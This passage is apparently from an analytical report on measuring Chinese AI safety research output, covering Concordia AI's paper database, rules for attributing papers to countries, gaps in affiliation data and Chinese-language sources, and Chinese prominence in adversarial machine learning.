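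These rates are out of date. Concordia published a newer edition of its report on the field in 2025, listed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, and another on 14 July 2026 with an interactive website, announced in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The 2026 edition is the place to look for a current rate.

### An organisation that counts the field and works in it

Concordia AI is a social enterprise that advises on AI safety and governance, supports people working on safety in China, and promotes international cooperation. In the first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, it describes itself as independent and says that no government or political group funds it, but it does not name its funders there. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, independent safety groups in China have very little money, partly because the law makes it hard for private and foreign donors to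 support them.

Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2023). He rejects the claim that China does not care about AI safety, to which his organisation's count is relevant, in his *Time* article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*

Among Chinese laboratories, Concordia works most visibly with Shanghai AI Laboratory. The two followed their joint risk framework with a technical report that applies it. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, spoke at Concordia's safety forum in Shanghai in July 2026. Concordia also runs a platform for testing the risks of frontier models, so it evaluates some of the developers whose research it counts.

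ChinaTalk reported in October 2026 that Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for roughly one in ten papers in the database. Concordia is therefore counting a close partner's work, and a high total would support its founder's argument.

That is a reason to check the count, but there is little sign that Concordia has inflated it. Concordia counts only papers on frontier models, which excludes many that would have raised the total. It has also published findings that don't help its case, such as a shortage of interpretability research and a possible levelling off of interest in safety by the end of 2024. The database is public, so readers can check whether any listed paper belongs, but it is harder to find papers that Concordia missed.

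### How papers enter the database

The database starts in April 2023 and includes preprints as well as published papers. To qualify, a paper must have what *The State of AI Safety in China* calls a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors" and must study a frontier model. Concordia counts general models such as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, and Meta's Llama 2 as frontier models, but not the older GPT-3. It also counts narrow models that could be dangerous, such as those for bioengineering, but not AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

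Concordia excludes most security research, including work on protecting a model's data or the buildings that house it. It does count papers on adversarial attacks against frontier models and on the use of such models in cyberattacks or in making biological and chemical weapons. It excludes work on lethal autonomous weapons because its report does not cover military risks.

Under these rules, Concordia AI counts a paper on jailbreaking a chatbot but not one on fooling a car's camera with stickers. The Emerging Technology Observatory would count both.

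Concordia sorts the papers it counts into six research directions, adapted from the work of the American safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. The examples come from Concordia's spring 2024 report, except the last, which is part of the definition.

| Direction | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling a system's tendencies and making its actions good for society | A Fudan University method for aligning AI agents with social norms |
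| Robustness | Withstanding outside interference | A test by Tsinghua University and the company RealAI of image attacks on two chatbots |
| Systemic safety | Wider risks, such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes | A set of tests for misuse in chemistry, from Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China |
| Monitoring (evaluations) | Detecting dangerous capabilities as they emerge | A Shanghai AI Laboratory benchmark with questions on biological harms and malware |
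| Monitoring (interpretability) | Explaining a model's internal behaviour | A Peking University study that decoded beliefs from a model's internal activity |
| Monitoring (other) | Remaining work on monitoring | Trojans, or calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) |

Alignment was the largest research direction in spring 2024, and Concordia also described robustness work as strong. Interpretability papers were scarce, partly because the database excludes research on models below the frontier. *The State of AI Safety in China* notes that much Chinese interpretability research used such models. Small models take fewer resources to study and their internal workings are easier to trace, so excluding them is likely to remove more interpretability papers than jailbreak papers.

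Interpretability papers were still a small part of the total at the end of 2024, but their number and share had grown. Concordia AI found that researchers were increasingly using interpretability tools to monitor models and intervene in their behaviour, after little such work in 2023. AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, had also become a popular subject. Seventeen papers from 2024, about 8% of the year's total, had "agent" in the title.

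### When the increase happened

Concordia has reported the rate for two overlapping pairs of periods. The months in the first two rows are inferred from the database's start in April 2023, and each total is the rate multiplied by the number of months.

| Period | Papers per month | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | 42 |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 | 90 |
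| April to December 2023 | about 7 | 63 |
| January to mid-December 2024 | 18 | 207 |

The overlap makes it possible to estimate when output rose. If there were 63 papers from April to December 2023 and 42 of them had appeared by October, about 21 came out in November and December, roughly ten a month. That leaves 69 of the 90 papers in the second row for January to April 2024, about 17 a month. The remaining months of 2024 then averaged about 18.

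On this estimate, output nearly tripled between mid-2023 and early 2024 and then hardly changed. The inputs are rounded, so the figure for November and December could easily be off by several papers a month. The plateau is better supported, because Concordia AI also describes the 2024 rate as steady and suggests that interest may have levelled off after its sharp rise following ChatGPT's release.

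In early 2025 Concordia expected Chinese research to keep its momentum, and to speed up if agents, robots or AI for science attracted more attention. ChinaTalk's October 2026 article describes technical safety research in China as still growing. Concordia's newsletter still highlights new work, such as the benchmarks for cyber offence in *AI Safety in China #24*, but it covers only selected papers, so it can't be used to calculate a monthly publication rate.

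### The research groups

Concordia also lists the groups behind the papers. It looks at the last two or three authors of each paper, known as anchor authors, who usually directed the work. A group qualifies if at least one member is an anchor author on three or more papers in the database.

Eleven groups met this standard in May 2024, most of them at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. Concordia's first list, from October 2023, had 13 groups but used a lower standard. For the 2024 list, Concordia dropped five groups that had published too little, merged two at Tsinghua whose relevant work Huang Minlie led, and added four, so the drop from 13 to 11 is not evidence of a decline.

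Only two company laboratories qualified for the list in May 2024, apparently ByteDance's Responsible AI team and Microsoft Research Asia. Their links to China were looser than the list suggests, because researchers in the United States did the ByteDance work and Microsoft Research Asia belongs to an American company.

Concordia judged the groups' quality by checking whether their anchor authors had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or ranked among the most cited 2% of scientists in their field. Eight of the 11 groups had at least one such author. Concordia treats this as a sign that their future safety work will be good, but calls the measures incomplete and slow to reflect recent work. For example, an award for a paper on machine translation is weak evidence that its author can design a good test for deception.

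By December 2024 the list had grown to 24 groups, including five company laboratories. Concordia AI suggests that more researchers may have been making frontier safety their main focus, since the number of groups grew while the publication rate held steady.

A simpler explanation is the passage of time, which could account for most of the new groups unless Concordia counted only recent papers for the December list. A professor who published one frontier safety paper every six months, starting in June 2023, would have had two by May 2024 and three by the end of June. The professor's group would have missed the first list and joined the second without publishing any faster. The database grew from about 132 papers to about 270 between the two lists, with roughly one qualifying group for every 12 papers in May and one for every 11 in December.

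### What else could explain the growth in papers

Chance can't explain the rise from six papers a month to nearly 15. These rates are based on totals of 42 and 90 papers, so random variation would typically shift the first by about one paper a month and the second by less than two.

A general boom in language-model research could explain much more of the growth. Suppose Chinese researchers published 1,000 papers of every kind on frontier models in one year and 2,500 in the next. If safety papers rose from 84 to 216 (Concordia's monthly rates multiplied by 12), their share would go from 8.4% to 8.6%. The two totals are invented, and Concordia doesn't report the real ones.

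Researchers already working on safety could also have raised the count by changing the models they studied. If a laboratory wrote ten papers a year on robustness and moved six of them from image classifiers to chatbots, Concordia would record six new safety papers and the Emerging Technology Observatory would record none. By the Observatory's count, Chinese safety papers grew about 36% a year from 2019 to 2024, assuming a steady pace, while Concordia's monthly rate rose by more than 150% from 2023 to 2024. Some of that difference probably comes from researchers moving to larger models.

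The starting date also makes the growth look steeper. The database begins about four months after ChatGPT's release, and university groups had few frontier models to experiment on until July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2, which researchers could download and modify.

Better searching is a weaker explanation for the increase. If true output had been 18 papers a month throughout, Concordia would have had to miss about six in ten eligible papers from 2023 and none from 2024. There is also no sign that it later found many missed papers, since its updated average for 2023, about seven a month, is slightly lower than expected from the earlier figures. However, Concordia may not have searched 2023 again, in which case the updated average cannot show whether it had missed papers.

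A change in the counting rules is hard to rule out because the meaning of "frontier" changes as the technology advances. If GPT-3.5 remained the minimum, more models passed it each year, including small ones that a university could run cheaply, so more papers qualified. If Concordia raised the minimum, some papers that would have qualified in 2023 did not in 2024. An analyst could avoid this problem with a fixed list of eligible models, but the list would soon be out of date.

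The evidence supports a real increase in Chinese papers on the safety of large models, concentrated in the months around the start of 2024. The Observatory's data suggest that safety's share of all Chinese AI research also grew. It is not yet known whether its share of research on language models grew, because no one has counted all the Chinese papers on those models.

### What a comparison with Western output would need

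Technical research on frontier safety has a long history in the United States and is relatively new in China, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which gives no counts. Concordia's database has no Western counterpart, so it can't be used to measure the difference. Comparing its 18 papers a month with another source's count of American papers would mostly show how the two sources differ in what they count as frontier safety research.

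A fair comparison would apply Concordia's rules to papers from every country over the same months. The people choosing papers should not see the authors' names or employers, which might bias them toward one country. They would also need a rule for a "substantial" American contribution that matches the Chinese one, and they would have to decide how to count joint papers. Many American safety researchers publish some work only on company websites or research forums, so a count limited to papers and preprints would probably understate American output more than Chinese.

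Silva and Oduro's set of 2,182 conference papers may offer a quicker way to estimate national shares of safety research. Their definition of safety is fairly close to Concordia's, and they applied it regardless of country. Adding author affiliations would give each country's share at ten conferences, but would not cover preprints.

The same papers could be used to estimate how many Concordia misses. If 100 of the Chinese papers in that set met Concordia's rules and 60 of those were in its database, its recall would be about 60%, provided the conference papers were typical of the rest. Repeating the check for 2023 and for 2024 would show whether better searching had contributed to the growth. The Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit, also follows Chinese safety publications, as its *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* explains. Its selections could serve as another list, but they would probably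 make Concordia's recall look too high, since both organisations are likely to notice papers from well-known groups.

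## Deciding whether a paper is Chinese

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* lists the Responsible AI team at ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, as a key Chinese safety group, but the team's safety researchers worked in the United States. The team published papers on watermarking machine-written text and on unlearning, which makes a trained model forget harmful material. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, put one of the team's unlearning papers on a list of the best safety papers of 2023.

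Whether a paper is Chinese can depend on whether an analyst goes by the employer's home country or by where the authors work. Databases often fail to separate the two because many authors give little more than their employer's name, which software then looks up in a registry of organisations. If a researcher in California writes only "ByteDance", the software will probably assign the paper to China.

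Microsoft Research Asia, also on Concordia's list, is the opposite case, with an American owner and a staff in Beijing. MacroPolo (2019), a think tank that tracked where AI researchers trained and worked, counted it as American because Microsoft has its headquarters in the United States. Concordia lists both this laboratory and ByteDance's team, so either a Chinese owner or a staff in China seems to be enough. That is reasonable for a directory of research groups, but under the same rule both laboratories' papers would also count as American.

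Counting Hong Kong as part of China can give China a majority. At the 2026 ICLR conference, mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contribution from the top 50 institutions and Hong Kong for 7.7%, which together make just over half, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). MacroPolo counts Hong Kong institutions as Chinese, while Stanford HAI lists them separately. Adding Hong Kong's 98 responsible-AI papers for 2025 to the mainland's 812 would raise the number of Chinese papers per American paper from 2.06 to at most 2.31, since some papers have authors in both places. The Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen has its campus on the mainland, despite its name.

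Chinese-born researchers at Western institutions are a much larger group. Yang Zhilin graduated from Tsinghua in 2015 and went to Carnegie Mellon for his doctorate, where he was lead author of several widely cited papers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) recounts that in 2023 he returned to China and founded the AI company Moonshot AI. The usual rule goes by the author's employer at the time, so his Carnegie Mellon papers count as American. Using each author's latest employer instead would reclassify them as Chinese years after publication.

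### Five authors, seven answers

Analysts who agree on where every author works can still disagree about who gets the credit for a joint paper.

Full counting credits a whole paper to every country with an author on it. Fractional counting splits the paper between those countries, either by their number of authors, as Hung does, or equally. First-author counting gives the whole paper to the first author's country. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and is often a doctoral student.

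Anchor-author counting would assign a paper to each country represented among its last two or three authors, extending the method Concordia uses to identify research groups. Some publishers instead use the country of the corresponding author, who handles correspondence about the paper. On that basis, China accounted for 40% of the 40,000 articles the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

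A hypothetical paper has five authors. The first three work in Beijing, the fourth in California, and the fifth, who is the corresponding author, in Singapore.

| Rule | China | United States | Singapore | China's total from ten such papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Fractional, by country | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
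| First author | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Anchor authors, last two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anchor authors, last three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Corresponding author | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

China's total from the ten papers ranges from zero to ten depending on the counting rule, although people in Beijing hold 30 of the 50 author positions. If the rule uses anchor authors, the total depends entirely on whether the analyst counts the last two names or the last three as anchors.

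The extremes occur partly because all ten papers list their authors in the same order. If the order were random, first-author counting would give China six papers on average, and counting the last two authors would give it nine. Real author lists don't always reflect who did what. In much of theoretical computer science, authors are listed alphabetically, so an author called Zhang will seldom come first and will often appear to be the senior author.

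The choice of rule also changes the comparison between countries. On these ten papers, China and the United States tie with ten each under full counting, but dividing the credit by author puts China ahead by six to two. Full counting favours a country whose researchers contribute small parts to many papers. Dividing by author is probably the best of these rules for estimating how much research a country does, because it gives three researchers in Beijing more weight than one in Singapore. It is still crude, because an author who ran every experiment gets the same credit as one who commented on a draft.

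### Missing and mistaken affiliations

All of these rules require knowing where the authors work, and databases often lack that information. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, August 2026) shows how large the gap can be. It examines which language models scientists use in their research, particularly how often they choose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. To compare researchers in China with others, Dunivin looked in OpenAlex, the free catalogue that Stanford HAI and Hung also use, for the countries of each paper's first and last authors.

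Dunivin checked 62,448 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that each used a single family of models. OpenAlex's paper records gave a country for the first or last author for only 42.6% of them. Dunivin then searched OpenAlex's separate author profiles for an institution dated to the year of the paper, which raised coverage to 77.1%. Accepting an author's last known institution where the profile had no match for that year added only about one percentage point, so Dunivin used those institutions only to check the results.

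| Papers | Country found in the paper's record | Country found after adding author profiles |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 42.6% | 77.1% |
| First or last author has a Chinese name | 34.6% | 83.5% |
| Other names | 54.9% | 85.4% |
| Papers using Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba | 12.4% | 49.6% |
| Papers from 2026 using Qwen | 8.9% | 39.5% |

The final figure for all papers is lower than the figure for either name group because it also includes papers where Dunivin could not classify any author's name, and none of those papers has a country.

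Before Dunivin added the profiles, papers by people with Chinese names were more than a third less likely than the others to have a country recorded. Many of these people work in China, so an analyst who relied on the paper records alone would probably have undercounted China. ETO counts 0.57 Chinese safety papers for each American one. If the gaps in its data resemble those in OpenAlex, the true ratio is higher, but they may follow a different pattern.

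The profiles almost closed the gap between the two name groups for the period as a whole, but not for the newest papers. Dunivin had a country for 92.9% of 2023 papers with Chinese author names and 91.1% of the others. For papers from the first half of 2026, the figures were 62.8% and 77.2%. Dunivin could not establish the cause, but suggests that OpenAlex may be slow to index recent work and that many of the authors may be new researchers with sparse profiles. A fall in China's share in the latest year of such data may therefore only reflect incomplete records.

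A database with better coverage can still list the wrong countries. Chinese names lose their tones and characters in Latin script, so many different names have the same spelling, and a database can merge several people called Wei Wang into one profile. If one of them works in Beijing and another in Toronto, a search for either may return both China and Canada, and Dunivin's method keeps every country that the profile lists for the year. A researcher who took a job in another country in the middle of the year is also assigned both countries, even if the database is correct.

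Some authors also hold posts in two countries. Hung warns that fractional counting does not fully solve this problem, because the result depends on how OpenAlex recorded the author's affiliations, which may be inconsistent. Suppose the Californian author of the invented paper also has a part-time chair at Tsinghua. China's share is 0.6 if the database records only the American post, 0.7 if the analyst splits that author's credit between the two countries, and 0.8 if the database records only the Chinese post. Under the rule that takes the last two authors, the Tsinghua chair alone would raise China's count from zero papers to one.

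### Names as a substitute for affiliations

Using authors' names to classify papers with missing affiliations can inflate the count of Chinese papers. Dunivin classified names but kept the result separate from affiliation. In a sample of 48,129 papers, 28.9% had a first or last author at a Chinese institution. Another 11.5% had no recorded Chinese institution but had a first or last author with a Chinese name. Counting both groups as Chinese would give a total 40% larger than counting by institution alone.

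Dunivin's classifier uses lists of surnames and of the syllables in romanised Chinese, with extra rules for ambiguous names such as "Lee", which can be Chinese, Korean or English. In a test on 500,000 names, 89.8% of the names it flagged were labelled Chinese, and it flagged 91.1% of the names labelled Chinese. The labels came from other rough rules rather than from people checking each name, so Dunivin presents these figures as agreement between two methods, not as accuracy.

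The classifier would be less precise in a group with few Chinese names. In the test it wrongly flagged about 2.3% of non-Chinese names. Among 1,000 authors of whom 50 have Chinese names, it would find about 46 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 22 others, so roughly a third of the names it flagged would be mistakes.

Author names cannot show whether a paper is Chinese, even if a classifier recognises every Chinese name. A third-generation Californian called Chen has a Chinese name, as do many people in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan. Many Tibetan and Uyghur researchers at Chinese universities do not have Chinese names. Dunivin uses names only as a rough sign of a linguistic or cultural connection and says that names do not identify nationality or location.

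Dunivin's results also suggest that an author's name and workplace measure different things. After adjustment for date and research field, papers from Chinese institutions had a 37.1% probability of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026. For papers whose only link to China was an author's name, the probability was 15.4%, much closer to the 9.2% for papers with no link.

### Where Chinese-trained researchers work

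Studies of migration usually classify researchers by where they studied, because few sources record where an author was born. The longest series covers authors at the NeurIPS conference and treats the country where a researcher earned an undergraduate degree as the country of origin. MacroPolo produced the first two editions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* continued the series in September 2026, after MacroPolo closed. The 2019 figures below are from Sheehan and Zhuang, and the rest are from the Carnegie Endowment.

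| NeurIPS | Authors with a first degree from China | Share of those authors working in China | All authors working in China | All authors working in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 37% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | 46% | 57% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025 | 57% | 69% | 41% | 34% |

The 2019 sample had only 675 authors, about 200 of them with Chinese degrees, so the 37% could easily be off by seven points, but the change since then is far too large to be sampling error. The 2025 sample has 10,280 authors but, as Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* points out, it relies on people who keep structured profiles of their education and employment. If researchers in China keep such profiles less often than those in America, the Chinese figures are too low. The Carnegie Endowment says it kept MacroPolo's method. If that includes assigning companies to the country of their headquarters,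 some of the people it places in the United States work in Beijing.

Half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 began their careers in China, according to data from *The Economist* cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

Most of the change comes from researchers who never left China, as a growing share of those who trained there took jobs there. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 Chinese-trained researchers in the 2019 sample who were then at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

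Classifying authors by first degree rather than workplace greatly changes the comparison between China and the United States. The 2025 sample has 1.2 authors working in China for each one working in the United States. Only 13% of the sample took a first degree in the United States, so authors who took theirs in China outnumber them by more than four to one.

Where researchers studied is also an imperfect guide to where they were born. A student who leaves Shanghai at 18 for a university in Michigan counts as American, and a Korean who studies in Beijing counts as Chinese.

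An analyst might still want to know where a paper's authors trained. The Hoover Institution examined the 356 people who wrote the seven main papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could find, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of those now work in China. The papers are Chinese by workplace, which is the right classification for measuring what laboratories in China produce. But a university tracking where its former students take their skills needs career histories, and a government reviewing its visa rules needs to know researchers' citizenship, which can't be determined from a name or a degree.

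Workplace is the best guide for comparing how much safety research each country supports, because employers and funders largely decide what their researchers can work on. But counting by workplace doesn't show how much of the American total comes from people who trained in China. The NeurIPS studies don't show this either, because they cover AI research in general and don't report safety researchers separately.

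## Chinese-language and unpublished work that English databases miss

Most counts of AI safety research use English-language sources, which leave out many Chinese journals. These counts also leave out research that never becomes a paper, in China or elsewhere. The missing journals could contain thousands of Chinese safety papers, but probably few on the most advanced models, because leading Chinese groups mostly publish that work in English.

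### Counting with and without CNKI

*Counting AI Research* compared trends in AI publications with and without the Chinese-language database CNKI. CSET had combined CNKI with five mainly English-language sources, including Web of Science and arXiv. The study counted papers and did not analyze citations.

CSET's later study, *Identifying AI Research*, describes three collections of papers from 2010 onwards and shows how much the choice of source can matter.

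| | arXiv preprints | Papers at top AI conferences | CSET's full corpus, with CNKI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title or abstract in Chinese | 2% | 1% | 21% |
| Author at a Chinese organisation | 9% | 25% | 39% |
| Author at an American organisation | 25% | 45% | 13% |

The United States leads in the first two collections, and China leads by three to one in the third. Language explains only part of the difference, because the full corpus covers every branch of science while arXiv covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science.

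The figures for AI papers allow a rough estimate of CNKI's contribution. CSET's classifier, which reads only English text, found 2.7 million AI papers in the full corpus. Of these, 38% had authors from Chinese organisations and 14% had authors from American ones. About 19% of the papers, or 515,000, had a title or abstract in Chinese as well as in English, and many of these probably came from CNKI. If all 515,000 came from CNKI and had Chinese authors, removing them would lower China's share to about 23% and raise the American share to 17%. ETO's English-language figures for 2017–2022 are similar, at 25% and 18%, although they cover different years.

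### Why the Observatory leaves these papers out

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of CSET, no longer uses CNKI data in its safety count. CSET used to get the data through East View, an American distributor, and still listed CNKI as a source in July 2023. The current documentation lists five sources, none of them Chinese. ETO says that it and many other organisations outside China have lost access to journals that earlier versions of the corpus covered better. In the Almanac's documentation, ETO attributes this to Chinese policies, but it does not name the policies or date the change.

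Language is the other obstacle, because ETO's classifiers need an English title or abstract and ETO considers it too expensive to translate all the papers that have neither. In 2022 CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)* got around this by also using Chinese key phrases to search for AI papers, which the Almanac does not do.

Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes CSET's AI counts, warns about both the language rule and the missing journals. The missing journals probably matter more. When CSET searched its full corpus with English and Chinese keywords, 26% of the AI papers had Chinese text, but 96% had English text. So at most 4% were in Chinese alone, and at least 85% of the papers with Chinese text also had an English title or abstract. Most papers with Chinese text would therefore pass ETO's language rule if ETO could still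 obtain the records. However, the search covered only papers with a citation link to another paper, and Chinese-only articles may be more common among the rest.

The loss of access also makes earlier research hard to repeat. A team outside China that kept an old copy of the data could check CSET's figures for the years it covers, but most could not extend the comparison to 2025. Toner and Acharya's search with Chinese keywords is hard to repeat for the same reason. It found no additional clusters of safety research, but it predates ChatGPT, and the result may have changed since. Comparisons over time are also unreliable if one figure includes CNKI and the next does not, because China's output could appear to fall when only the sources had changed.

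### What appears in Chinese

East View's *China Research Spotlight AI* put CNKI's holdings on AI at nearly 167,000 journal articles and 27,000 theses in about 2021. There seems to be no published count of how many concern safety. Relevant articles may use the label "trustworthy AI", which covers reliability, explainability and fairness, or "content security", which means keeping harmful or prohibited material out of a system's output. Content security could include methods that stop a chatbot from giving bomb-making instructions as well as methods that stop it from discussing banned political topics. An analyst would have to decide whether both are safety research.

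Adding theses to a count would include some research twice, because doctoral students often build their theses from papers that have already appeared in English. A study can also be counted twice if a team publishes it as a journal article in both Chinese and English. ETO's software is less likely to spot the duplicate when the two records are in different languages.

State institutes also publish technical work as reports, outside journals. One example is the November 2025 safety report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The report includes results from tests of Chinese models, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba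 and Zhipu, and rated two as high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". In a separate test with Ant Group, it found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories.

Researchers elsewhere might publish experimental results like these at a conference, but CAICT's are harder to check because it doesn't name most of the models. They are also easy to overlook. Ding, a foreign analyst who reads Chinese and follows CAICT closely, had concluded that its safety benchmark was shrinking because an update in May 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). He later found the assessments of the 15 models, which tested coding, and corrected himself.

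ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that a report by four authors from CAICT, an industry alliance and two ministries cites JailbreakRadar, a paper on jailbreaks from a German research centre. Citation indexes generally do not cover such reports, so they would miss this sign of the German paper's influence in China.

Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a 90-page report on the safety of AI agents from TC260, a national standards committee. The report divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, identifies 11 threats, and recommends countermeasures for each. Most of the threats are everyday operational risks such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the report also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. It proposes eight new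 standards, six of them for the next year or two.

The TC260 report is more a technical survey and work plan than an experiment, so an analyst could reasonably leave it out of a research count. But it could lead to standards that Chinese companies follow, so it may affect how they build agents more than many of the counted papers do.

### Which way the bias runs

Leaving out Chinese-language papers lowers China's count of safety papers, but it could also overstate safety's share of Chinese AI research. ETO's figures for 2019–2024 put that share at 1.5% of papers. Suppose, using invented figures, that the missing journals contained 200,000 more AI papers and 1% of those were about safety. China would gain 2,000 safety papers, an increase of 30%, but safety's share would fall to 1.3%. If more than 1.5% of the missing papers were about safety, the share would rise.

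Omitting Chinese-language papers probably has little effect on counts of frontier research, because Chinese groups that want recognition in machine learning publish at international conferences. In CSET's data, one in four papers at the top AI conferences had a Chinese affiliation, but only one in a hundred had any Chinese text. CSET also found that China's share of papers at 13 leading conferences rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019.

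Recent safety work follows the same pattern. The issue of Concordia AI's newsletter that summarises the TC260 report also lists 12 technical papers, mostly from early 2026, by authors at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan, Tsinghua and other institutions. All 12 have English titles. Concordia writes the newsletter for foreign readers and may prefer papers they can read, but the same issue also covers Chinese-language regulations and reports.

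Adding a Chinese-language source such as CNKI does not always improve China's ranking. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* compared its results with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). Using Web of Science, ASPI found that China produced more highly cited machine learning research than the United States from 2018 to 2022. CSET found the reverse, even though its corpus included CNKI. The two teams also differed in how they identified papers, divided credit and set citation thresholds, and these differences evidently outweighed any advantage CNKI gave China.

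### Western work outside the databases

ETO's corpus usually misses experiments described only on a laboratory's blog or on a forum such as LessWrong. It includes research that laboratories post on arXiv, as many do. CSET found that most of the publications on OpenAI's website were arXiv preprints, and that one of them, "Deep Double Descent", was among the most cited AI papers of 2019.

Publication counts also omit system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models to report their tests and known risks. A system card can contain months of safety work, as CAICT's test results can, so an analyst who adds CAICT's reports to the Chinese total should add system cards to the American one. Neither addition would change totals in the thousands by much, because there are few of these documents and each would count as one paper. Forum posts could have a larger effect, but they range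 from original experiments to brief opinions, and someone would have to sort them.

Outsiders cannot count research that organisations keep internal. The Emerging Technology Observatory says it cannot know how much commercial and military research stays hidden or how including it would change its figures. American companies release more of the leading models, so they may well have more unpublished safety work, but Chinese companies also test models without publishing the results.

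### How many missing papers would close the gap

ETO counts 11,829 American safety papers and 6,772 Chinese ones for 2019–2024, a difference of 5,057. If the American count were complete, the two countries would be equal only if ETO had missed that many Chinese papers, which would mean it captured 57% of China's output.

Every missing American paper raises that requirement by one:

missing Chinese papers needed = 5,057 + missing American papers

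| Missing American papers, as a share of those counted | Number of missing American papers | Missing Chinese papers needed | As a share of Chinese papers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5,057 | 75% |
| 10% | 1,183 | 6,240 | 92% |
| 25% | 2,957 | 8,014 | 118% |
| 50% | 5,915 | 10,972 | 162% |

Chinese-language publishing could supply much of the 5,057. The 515,000 AI papers with text in both languages appeared over about 13 years, or about 240,000 every six years. If 1.5% of those were about safety, as in ETO's Chinese data, that would be about 3,500 papers. Adding them all would raise the number of Chinese papers per American paper from 0.57 to 0.87. East View's figures give a lower estimate of about 2,900 at the same rate, even if all 194,000 of its articles and theses came from a single six-year period.

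Both estimates could be too high, because some of these papers are also in the sources that ETO still uses, and authors who publish in Chinese may write less about safety. They could also be too low, since Chinese AI output has grown and the most recent six years probably contain more papers than average. The safety rate is the easiest of these unknowns to measure. Someone with access to CNKI could read the abstracts of 5,000 randomly chosen AI articles. At a rate of 1.5%, about 75 would be safety papers, which is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a quarter of its value.

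The missing papers are less likely to close the gap in top-cited articles, where ETO counts 1,643 with American authors and 916 with Chinese authors. Articles in journals that most foreign researchers can't search will seldom collect enough citations to rank among the top-cited, especially when the databases also miss citations from other Chinese journals.

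## Chinese research on adversarial attacks, backdoors and jailbreaks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack AI models and how to defend them. China leads the United States in this subject, although it trails in most counts of AI safety research. ETO counts 8,984 articles on adversarial machine learning with Chinese authors from 2019 to 2024, or 27% of the world total, and 6,064 with American authors, or 18%. Chinese output doubled over the period, while American output fell by 9%. China also has a larger share of the subject's top-cited articles, at 32% to the United States' 26%. For AI safety as a whole, China has 16% of top-cited articles and the United States has 30%.

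Nine of the ten most prolific organisations are Chinese, and the other is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The Chinese Academy of Sciences ranks first with 545 articles and Tsinghua second with 384. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, which belongs to the academy, ranks third, and some of its 355 articles probably count towards both totals. Among companies, Tencent (128 articles) and Alibaba (125) are close behind Microsoft (140).

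The evidence is thin, because these country figures all come from one source. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language-processing systems. It found that most of the research came from institutions in Asia, but it reported affiliations by continent rather than by country. Nobody seems to have counted jailbreak papers by country.

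ETO's category may also be too broad. It probably relies on a method developed by CSET that compares each paper's text with Wikipedia's text on a subject. This method could include papers on generative adversarial networks, which create images by training two networks against each other and are usually unrelated to attacks. Other image generators have since displaced these networks, which might explain some of the fall in American output.

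At least 2,212 of the Chinese articles, about a quarter, are missing from ETO's count of AI safety papers, which includes only 6,772 Chinese articles across all safety topics. ETO has undercounted Chinese safety research if many of the missing articles are about making models robust, which it counts as safety. If most are about generating images, it has instead overcounted Chinese work on attacks and defences.

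### How adversarial training works

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to make it fail. Madry and colleagues at MIT gave the standard formulation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018):

minimise over θ the average, over all examples (x, y), of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ of size at most ε ]

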